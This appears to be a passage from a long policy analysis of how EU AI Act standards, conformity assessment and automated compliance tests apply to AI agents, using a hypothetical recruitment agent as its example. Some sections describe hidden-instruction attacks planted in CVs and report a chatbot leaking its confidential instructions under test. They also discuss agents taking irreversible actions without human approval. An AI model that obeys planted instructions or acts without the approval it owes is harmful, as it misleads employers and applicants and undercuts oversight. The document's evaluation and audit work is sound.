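Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

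The case is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and because the chatbot only gave information. The principle should apply more strongly to an agent that acts, since a customer can at least check what a chatbot tells him. A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result that February. A business information service had used automated software to process public registers and wrongly reported that a company was facing deletion for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use the software.

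*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the recruitment agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone they had delegated a task to. The court reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 the court let him seek out other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

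Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But the court's theory would let an applicant sue the company that built the ranking. That company knows most about how the ranking works and can correct it for every employer at once. EU employment discrimination law mainly targets employers, so an applicant in Lyon would need a basis in French law to sue the software company.

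## Standards and conformity assessment under the AI Act

Courts usually examine an agent only after someone has complained of harm, but the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk agent to check beforehand that it meets the legal requirements. Many of those requirements are too vague to test directly, such as the requirement to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the EU has long done for products such as toys and lifts.

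### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

A legal requirement becomes a technical check in six steps.

1. The European Commission requests standards. It sent its first request for the AI Act in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of standards bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU.
2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies send experts to it.
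3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which each national body collects comments in its own country. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gave people there two months to comment on a draft about human oversight.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
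6. From then on, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The last step shifts the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose an authority suspects that the recruitment agent wrongly rejects too many people. If no harmonised standard exists, the software company has to persuade the authority that its own test method was adequate. If the company followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, the authority has to show that the agent breaches the Act anyway. Companies may still demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but few small ones will want to.

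CEN and CENELEC shortened this process in October 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can be published after a positive enquiry without the vote in step 4. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that under it, comments from the enquiry will go into the next version of the standard. If a reviewer points out that a draft lacks a test for repeated runs, companies could therefore still rely on the version without that test until JTC 21 finishes a revision.

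### Three dates for EN 18286

By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed the process. Sources give different dates for this because they use "adopted" and "published" for different events.

The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The European Parliament's timeline lists the standard as published in October, but only its reference in the Journal was published then. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, mentions 19 October, when the Commission announced the citation.

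Companies that follow the European standard EN 18286 have had a presumption of conformity since 14 October. Before then, the standard was finished and anyone could buy and follow it, but it had no special legal effect.

### The standards still in preparation

The numbering of the other standards has changed. In the January 2026 working drafts that Nannini and colleagues studied, standard 18229 had two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 and accuracy and robustness in part 2. JTC 21 has since divided this material into five parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the first three separately. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes a transparency standard.

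| Standard | Subject | Main article of the Act | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft; German edition listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
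| 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 | Draft |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. JTC 21 is also writing prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment.

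The standards on accuracy and robustness matter most for an agent's predictability, and they are among the furthest behind. DIN dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk duties would originally have begun to apply. JTC 21 could use the earlier combined draft, but the software company still has no European standard for how often to repeat a run or how much a shortlist may change.

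Providers of general-purpose AI models have even fewer standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any for them by October 2026.

### Missed deadlines and the postponement

The Commission's 2023 standards request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission updated the request with a new deadline in August, which they also missed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards at a later meeting.

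Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days earlier. Its second recital attributes the change to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which together had made compliance a heavier burden than legislators expected.

Because harmonised standards are voluntary, the duties could have applied without them. A large company with its own lawyers and statisticians could have worked out a defensible test for wrongful rejections. A small software company would have had to guess, and in many countries it would have had no functioning authority to ask. The delay was therefore reasonable for small providers, but it makes job applicants wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

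The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final regulation sets fixed dates. Fixed dates are safer because experts from the companies that the Act regulates help write the standards. If the start had depended on when the standards were ready, those companies would have gained from every delay.

The fixed date leaves little time to finish the standards. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard on accuracy would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the duties for recruitment agents begin in December 2027. Skipping the vote could save some time. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, which also give a presumption of conformity.

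### What an auditor can verify with EN 18286

A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records through which a company controls its work. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. It must include a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

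*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes three basic checks for Article 17, all drawn from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. An assessor verifies that top management has issued a written quality policy, that the company keeps its procedures under version control, and that it audits itself periodically. An outsider can verify all three without running the AI system.

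EN 18286 goes into more detail. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on every stage from design to monitoring after release. An audit of the recruitment agent based on these clauses might look like this.

| Clause in the draft | What an auditor could verify | What the audit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, responsibility and authorities | A named manager has the power to stop a release | Whether the manager would use it |
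| Verification and validation | The company set its limits before testing and kept the results | Whether wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of qualified applicants is acceptable |
| Supply chain | A contract entitles the company to the model developer's documentation | Whether the model behaves consistently |
| Changes to AI systems | Someone assessed each new language model before release | Whether the new model ranks applicants as well as the old one |
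| Reporting serious incidents | A procedure specifies who reports and by when | Whether staff would recognise discrimination that builds up slowly |

Suppose the company's test plan lets the agent pass if at least three of the ten shortlisted names stay the same when a run is repeated. In the tests, four stay the same. The auditor finds complete results, a signed decision to release the agent, and a test plan that a manager approved before the tests. The process is in order, but the agent still replaces six of the ten people on a repeat run. A start-up with a far more consistent agent could fail the same audit because it never wrote down its procedures.

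ISO 9001 has long been mocked as a standard that would let a factory make concrete life jackets as long as it documented how. The draft of EN 18286 is meant to prevent this by defining quality as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, so documentation is not enough if the product breaches one of them. The definition helps less with the recruitment agent because the Act sets no numerical limit on how much a shortlist may vary, so the company can argue that its agent complies.

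Process checks are still useful because they let an auditor establish whether the company moved its limit after a bad result, and who agreed to the change. If the agent later harms someone, those records identify the people who have to explain the decision and make it harder for the company to claim that nobody had considered the risk.

### Which articles EN 18286 covers

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard mainly as a way to comply with Article 17. The standard's clauses on monitoring and incidents also help with Articles 72 and 73, because Article 17 requires procedures for both. A company cannot use EN 18286 to claim that its agent is accurate, robust or secure enough under Article 15.

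The standard's legal effect for Article 17 is open to question. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as the original Act does, which leaves out Article 17. Since the Commission has cited the standard anyway, authorities will probably treat compliance with it as good evidence, but on a strict reading they may not have to.

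The draft on risk management deals more directly with the agent's behaviour. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and contains clauses on test plans and testing in real-world conditions. It separates a hazard from the events that turn it into harm. For the recruitment agent, the hazard might be a tool that times out. The agent then scores an applicant without the second page of her CV, and the harm is a wrongful rejection. This distinction helps the provider see where to intervene, for example by stopping the agent from scoring an incomplete CV.

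The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An auditor could therefore verify that the software company has criteria and applied them, although the company would still choose the 2 per cent figure itself.

Nannini and colleagues list ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems, among the supporting standards. If two providers of recruitment agents calculated error rates by the same method, an employer could compare their agents, but would still need another basis for judging which rate is low enough.

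### Why the standards contain few numbers

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours standards with a small number of general requirements that apply across sectors, and special provisions for a sector only where strictly necessary. This keeps the rules manageable for a company that sells AI to both hospitals and employers, but it also makes numerical limits almost impossible to set, since no single error rate suits both.

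*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises how the result handles robustness and argues for standards that take the context of use into account. It describes ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, as high-level. The first part gives an overview of approaches, and the second covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A third part, on attacks and changes in input data, would be the most useful for a recruitment agent that reads hidden instructions and AI-written CVs, but it is still at the planning stage.

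The critics have the better argument for uses that are common and similar across companies. Many employers rank CVs, and a standard for that task could specify how to choose test applicants, how many times to repeat each run and which errors to report, even if it set no limit on them. Such a standard would be harder to write for a general office assistant because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

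### Internal control or a notified body

The Act provides two main routes for conformity assessment, the check that comes before release.

Under internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The software company first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the requirements on risk, data, logging, transparency, oversight and performance. Finally, it confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the agent in the EU database.

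The second route involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and later audits the provider.

The recruitment agent takes the first route, internal control, which Article 43 prescribes for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without such standards or specifications, a notified body must assess a biometric system, but a recruitment agent still goes through internal control. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure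 that already applies to the product, which often includes an outside assessment.

The CE marking on a recruitment agent means that the software company considers its own agent compliant, though an employer could easily misread it as independent approval. The company may hire an auditor to check its quality system against EN 18286, which would add some independent evidence, but the Act does not require this. The company takes legal responsibility for compliance when it signs the declaration of conformity, so a false declaration can lead to a fine.

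The Act relies heavily on self-assessment because, according to a recital, certifiers have limited experience with AI systems of this kind. That was a fair reason in 2024. Without a standard for consistency, a notified body would also have had to rely largely on the company's paperwork. But it could at least have run the same 400 CVs through the agent ten times and compared the shortlists, and it would not have profited from the sale. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III. Once standards for accuracy and robustness exist, the argument for leaving recruitment to self-assessment will be much weaker.

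### Private committees and value questions

Some choices in a standard involve values as well as technology. If a committee tells recruitment providers to report only overall accuracy, an agent that rejects everyone can still score very well. Requiring providers to report wrongful rejections gives more weight to applicants' interests. Engineers can explain what each metric measures, but they have no special authority to decide which errors matter most.

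Outsiders also find it difficult to see who makes these choices. In May 2025, a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission replied that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, said this seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

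On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission, but the request is well founded, because a standard that shifts the burden of proof in favour of companies affects people who had no part in writing it.

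Consumer groups and trade unions take part in standardisation alongside companies. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that a task force of the European trade union confederation met to prepare joint comments on two drafts. But taking part for years costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than charities. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society, calls for funding to help smaller groups participate. It also insists that standards remain technical tools and do not interfere with workers' rights.

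There are good reasons to let technical committees decide how to measure an agent's errors, but those reasons do not justify letting the committees decide how many wrongful rejections society should accept. Legislators lack the expertise to write test methods, and amending a law takes years. Standards are also voluntary, the Commission can refuse to cite a poor one, and evidence can overturn the presumption of conformity.

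JTC 21's risk management draft leaves the acceptable level to each provider, so a single company decides it with even less public scrutiny than a committee would receive. For common uses such as recruitment, the Commission could consult applicants' representatives and then set minimum levels in common specifications, leaving the measurement methods to JTC 21.

### Whether the drafts cover the risks of agents

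None of the planned standards is specifically about agents. In 2025, The Future Society predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents, and the working drafts of January 2026 are consistent with that prediction. Nannini and colleagues found that the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. The cybersecurity draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the standards partly address the problems particular to agents.

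General clauses can handle some of these problems well. A clause on changes to AI systems can apply to a new language model, and a clause on suppliers can apply to the company that developed it. This flexibility is useful because a standard written around the agents of 2025 would already be out of date.

Behavioural drift is harder for a standard to address. An auditor may confirm that the software company has a procedure for approving changes, while the behaviour of the agent in Lyon gradually changes through the notes it keeps, without triggering that procedure. To catch this, a standard would have to require the provider to test deployed copies of the agent, with their memories, at regular intervals. JTC 21 can still add this requirement, most naturally in the parts on accuracy and robustness.

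## Attempts to turn the AI Act into automated tests

The EU still has no official standard for accuracy or robustness, so several research groups have derived their own tests from the text of the Act. They split an article into separate claims, choose a measurable proxy for each and set a threshold the system must reach. Then they run the test and keep the result as evidence.

For the recruitment agent, Article 15's requirement of appropriate robustness might become the claim that applicants cannot manipulate the ranking. As a proxy for that claim, a test could use 200 CVs containing hidden instructions and require that the instructions fail to change the ranking in at least 95 per cent of cases. Software can run this test before every release and store the result. But a person has to decide whether hidden instructions are the right kind of manipulation to test and whether 95 per cent is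 enough, because the Act settles neither question.

Some automated tools rely on a company's description of its system, whereas the projects below run the model or the system itself. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can judge compliance from excerpts of technical documentation, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools that companies use to check their duties.

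### Which requirements have a usable test

Much of this work starts from COMPL-AI, a set of tests from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives 18 technical requirements for language models from the Act's articles and groups them under the six principles explained in Recital 27. The human oversight principle has no requirements because the researchers considered it a matter for the whole system, not the model.

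Twelve of the 18 requirements have benchmarks. Developers fill in forms for two others, environmental impact and a general description of the model. Two more, a summary of risks and a summary of evaluations, collect results from the other tests. The group found no adequate test for the last two, explainability and corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Corrigibility is a doubtful entry because the group took it from Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider before it adds uses to the high-risk list, so it isn't a direct duty of providers.

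The stand-ins vary in quality. For "robustness and predictability", the group gives a model the same quiz questions with spelling mistakes, in other dialects or reworded, and checks whether its answers stay consistent. This is close to the ordinary meaning of robustness, although it tests answers and not actions. The stand-in for interpretability is much looser. Articles 13 and 14 require that people can interpret a system's output, but the group knew of no method that worked well enough on large models, so it measured calibration. A recruiter may know that an agent's confidence is well calibrated without knowing why it gave an applicant 41 points out of 100.

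The group tested 12 models, and overall scores ran from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1. On robustness and predictability, the small model Mistral-7B scored 0.53 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90. No model scored above 0.63 on fairness. These models are now old, but the experiment also exposed weak tests. Every model scored 1 for privacy because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. This affects the overall score, which is a plain average of five group scores. Leaving out the privacy and data governance group, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00, would lower its overall score from 0.84 to 0.80.

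Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training. They did not base this conclusion on the scores, which they say nobody can use to determine compliance until standards exist. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* also notes that the scores are relative and that the group proposes no thresholds.

By March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI had rebuilt the *COMPL-AI* tests on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and were replacing tests that had become too easy. They warn in the project's repository that old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The current list includes realistic programming tasks but has no tests for privacy,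 copyright or watermarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a wider mismatch, in which regulators want evaluations of risk while most benchmarks measure performance.

### Qualities without an agreed definition

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses in its responsible-AI reviews. The dashboard follows COMPL-AI's list and can score the same 12 requirements, but a bank that has to approve a model must also address the other six. Since explainability and corrigibility have no agreed technical definition, named reviewers assess them against written criteria. The dashboard records the electricity that each test run uses as partial evidence of environmental impact, and staff complete forms for the remaining three requirements.

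The dashboard sensibly labels the human assessments and forms so that nobody mistakes them for measurements. A score for explainability would look more objective than a reviewer's opinion, but it would hide that someone had to invent the definition, whereas people can at least ask a named reviewer for reasons.

Measured scores can also be misleading. Quériaux and colleagues tested four small open models, and all four scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness. The software running the models did not supply the word probabilities that the proper test requires, so the dashboard used a simpler check. All four also scored 0.728 for privacy, because that test scanned 230 invented bank documents instead of the models.

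These two scores make up 40 per cent of the dashboard's overall "Trust Factor". Mistral 7B has a Trust Factor of 67 out of 100, but would have 54 without them. After a reviewer at the bank mistook a substitute check for the real test, the dashboard began marking substitute checks in its detailed results, but the overall gauge still does not distinguish them from real tests.

The dashboard colours results by thresholds of 0.40 and 0.70, which put all four models in the orange band. Quériaux and colleagues call these thresholds policy choices, not properties of the Act. With an upper threshold of 0.65, three of the models would have been green.

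The team also tested how well people read the results. Ten people each answered six questions using only the raw files, then six similar ones using the dashboard. Together they got 27 right with the files and 42 with the dashboard. Some of this gain may come from practice, since everyone used the raw files first. Nine of the ten were also AI researchers, not compliance staff. People did worse with the dashboard when asked how many benchmarks had run. Seven of ten could count them from the raw files, but only three could do so with the dashboard. The count matters because without it a reviewer can't tell how much to trust a good score.

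### Seven places where the Act's requirements break on language models

COMPL-AI and VERA test a language model, but the provider of a recruitment agent has to show that the whole system complies. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) therefore test deployed systems, including their logs, the documents they retrieve and how people review their output. They argue that legislators wrote Articles 8 to 15 for predictive AI, such as a program that calculates a credit score, and that the requirements fail in seven places when applied to language models.

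| Requirement | What goes wrong with a language model | What Paul and Nandy check |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same input can produce different outputs | Whether the company records which data and documents the system used |
| Documentation of training data (Articles 11 and 53) | A company that rents a model cannot document its training data | Whether the developer's summary exists, and where the company's own data came from |
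| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | New instructions or documents change behaviour while the model stays the same | Whether such changes trigger a new review |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The system acts faster than a person can follow | Whether irreversible actions wait for approval and people review enough of the rest |
| Robustness (Article 15) | There is no fixed set of correct outputs | Whether the system resists enough test attacks |
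| Foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Models can gain abilities that nobody predicted | Whether monthly tests reveal new abilities |
| Bias (Article 10) | Bias can lie in tone or emphasis | Whether the wording changes with a person's implied age, income, origin or gender |

Some of these problems are more serious than others. Article 9 already requires continuous risk management, so a company that changes its documents without checking the effect is probably breaching the Act. However, the Act doesn't precisely list which changes call for a new check. The bias problem applies to the recruitment agent's emails but less to its rankings, which can be compared between groups using ordinary statistics.

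Paul and Nandy turn the seven problems into 43 criteria in six modules: data lineage (7 criteria), output monitoring (5), human oversight (7), robustness testing (9), the risk register (8) and audit logging (7). Each criterion is a pass-or-fail test. Software runs the tests before release, at release and during use, and files each result under the relevant article.

### From Article 15 to pass or fail

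The robustness criterion RT-3 shows how this works. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. Paul and Nandy interpret this as a claim that the system resists attacks about as well as its provider says it does. Their stand-in is the share of test attacks that the system resists. The attacks include hidden instructions and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The threshold comes from a formula:

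threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level of robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop it is prepared to accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The code then makes two comparisons:

measured rate ≥ threshold

threshold ≥ floor

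The system passes if both are true. The software stores the result together with the baseline, tolerance and floor and the source of each.

Suppose the software company claims in its documentation that the recruitment agent resists 96 per cent of attacks. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a floor of 90 per cent, the threshold is 93 per cent. The agent passes if it resists 188 of 200 attacks (94 per cent) and fails if it resists 184 (92 per cent).

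If the company had claimed only 92 per cent, the baseline minus the tolerance would be 89 per cent, so the floor of 90 would become the threshold, and an agent that resists 184 attacks would pass. Providers therefore benefit from making modest claims, and only the floor limits how far they can lower the threshold. Paul and Nandy suggest taking the floor from a benchmark such as HELM, a broad collection of language model tests from Stanford University. But HELM was not designed to measure how well a recruitment agent copes with hidden instructions in CVs. Until a suitable standard exists, the company would have to rely largely on its own judgement for the floor as well. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

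The bias test has a different weakness, in that a company can make it easier to pass by using a smaller sample. The software sends the system requests that differ only in what they imply about the person, then compares eight features of the answers, such as how cautious or hedged they are. The system passes if no feature differs by a statistically significant amount. If an agent wrongly rejected 12 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men, a significance test on 100 of each would normally miss the difference, while a test on 2,000 of each would almost certainly find it. The criterion needs to set a minimum sample size or require the data to rule out differences above a set size.

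### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy tried the 43 criteria on two commercial systems. One was a high-risk chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. The other was a text generator that wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day and had only transparency duties. The automated tests found all twelve problems that lawyers and engineers had found in earlier manual audits, eight in the chatbot and four in the text generator.

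One problem was that the chatbot's operators rebuilt its document collection every week without checking the effect. Over six weeks, the share of domain questions on which it made things up rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The chatbot also failed the attack tests, in which 23 per cent of attempts extracted its confidential instructions and 8 per cent obtained advice it was not supposed to give. The paper reports these attack rates but not the threshold for failure, although its method depends on declaring one.

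The automated audit of the chatbot took 18 hours of work, 75 per cent less than the 72 hours for the manual audit. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. So automation mostly replaced the work of gathering evidence, and experts still had to interpret it. A company would also need time to adapt the attacks to its own field.

Finding twelve problems out of twelve is encouraging but doesn't show that the tests find every problem. If the problems were independent, a method that catches 78 per cent of them would still find all twelve about one time in twenty. The manual audit may also have missed problems, and this comparison could not reveal any that both methods missed. The researchers wrote the 43 criteria themselves, which makes the reported full coverage less impressive.

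Even a criterion that sounds exact can be ambiguous. Staff checked 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the software rated this as far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, staff would need to check 59 answers a day, so 50 is nearly enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, they could need to check up to 385.

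### A framework that covers agents

Neither of those systems was an agent that sends emails or changes databases. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for agents as well as for models that only produce text. The tests for agents assess the complete sequence of actions. Test software logs every tool call, makes some tools fail on purpose and sends stop signals to see whether the agent obeys. The results go into a profile of eight dimensions, including robustness, safety and oversight, each scored from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent").

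Two limits are meant to stop good results from hiding dangerous ones. If at least 20 per cent of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0. If the agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80 per cent of its high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight score cannot exceed 1.

These limits seem far too generous for the recruitment agent. It could send 78 of 390 rejections without approval and still reach the 80 per cent limit. Under the framework's default bands for oversight measures, 80 per cent counts as "excellent", but one more unapproved rejection would cap the agent's oversight score at "below expectations". Raza and colleagues say later versions may revise these default thresholds. They have not yet validated the framework on real systems, and their tests for groups of cooperating agents are not yet in operation.

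The group compares its framework with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, not with Articles 8 to 15, which will apply to the recruitment agent. It also says the framework does not replace a legal conformity assessment. The software company could use the methods for logging and fault testing but would need stricter limits of its own.

### What companies do at present

Few companies seem to use automated tests of this kind. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany, and surveyed 15 practitioners in early 2026. The survey's 58 questions covered how organisations prepare for the Act, how much work this takes and whether they would trust AI tools to help.

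Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least rather important for their work, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Six relied on documented reviews with checklists, tables or wikis. None reported collecting evidence automatically or building compliance checks into the release process. Seven spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory duties, and some expected this to rise by half once the Act fully applies. Twelve named legal and liability risks as a main concern.

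The sample is tiny, and Lai and colleagues recruited through their own networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about European companies in general. People who volunteer for such a survey are probably more interested in the Act than most, which suggests that other companies are even less prepared.

The answers also show that better software won't be enough, because respondents lacked time, realistic test data and customers' consent to use their data. The recruitment company would have the same problem, since a test of wrongful rejections needs real or realistic CVs and someone qualified to judge them. Most respondents wanted AI tools either to make suggestions or to work only with mandatory human approval, and most would tolerate an error rate of no more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error rate is high for a tool that checks legal duties, since a tool that assessed 43 criteria would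 get about four wrong.

### When a pass supports a claim of compliance

Passing an automated test shows that a chosen proxy for a legal duty met a chosen threshold. For some duties, that is nearly all compliance requires. For example, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and software can verify that they did. But checking that a file exists may not show whether a duty's purpose was met. Model developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, and Paul and Nandy's software checks that the summary is present and machine-readable, so a nearly useless summary could pass.

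Where the Act uses words such as "appropriate", passing a test supports a claim of compliance only if the test resembles the real task and its threshold is well justified. Suppose the software company tests the recruitment agent on several thousand varied CVs, and independent recruiters judge which applicants are qualified. The company sets its limit for wrongful rejections below the rate of human recruiters on the same CVs, and it tests the version that employers will use. Passing would then be good evidence for its accuracy claim. A high COMPL-AI score for the underlying language model would be weak evidence, because answering misspelt quiz questions is quite different from ranking applicants.

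Repeated use also weakens a test. If the company runs the same 200 attacks before every release, its engineers will learn to block them, and the measured rate will rise faster than the agent's real resistance. The company can reduce this problem by adding new attacks each time and hiding some of them from the engineers.

An authority can often learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because a pass covers only the attacks that the company tried. If hidden instructions change the ranking in a fifth of the tests, the agent has a serious weakness, wherever the exact threshold is set.

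None of these frameworks gives a presumption of conformity, so an authority can reject both the stand-in and the threshold. Paul and Nandy accept this and warn of "misplaced confidence" in a system that passes. They argue that every audit needs such choices, and that human auditors often make them without writing them down. If the company has to declare its baseline, tolerance and floor, an assessor can dispute each number. Paul and Nandy also expect to replace their thresholds as courts and standards bodies settle what the Act requires.

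This is a good argument for automated tests over an undocumented manual audit. An authority that sees a floor of 90 per cent can ask why it isn't 99. But the evidence stays in the provider's files unless an authority asks for it, so the applicants whom the threshold affects most could dispute it only if the company or an authority made it public.

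## Frameworks outside the EU

The software company may also want to sell its recruitment agent in New York, Singapore or Seoul. The AI Act would generally not apply if employers there used the agent only on local applicants. The company would instead face other rules on how reliably the agent must behave, who is accountable for it and what evidence to keep. Some of these rules are laws backed by fines, but most of the detailed guidance on agents is voluntary.

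### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

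NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Predictability is not among them. The closest is "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as a necessary condition for the others. The framework divides the work of achieving all seven into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the recruitment agent |
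|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibilities | A named director answers for the decision to sell the agent |
| Map | Describes the purpose, the setting and the people affected | The company lists the languages and kinds of job it expects |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | The company estimates the rate of wrongful rejections |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and decides whether to go ahead | The company can switch the agent off if errors rise |

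To measure validity and reliability, an organisation has to show that the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so. NIST wants it to test accuracy on realistic data that represent the expected conditions, and to document its method. NIST also suggests looking at false positives and false negatives separately and breaking the results down by group. The organisation should also record where its results may not hold and which risks it cannot measure. People who did not build the system, from inside or outside the organisation, should take part in regular assessments.

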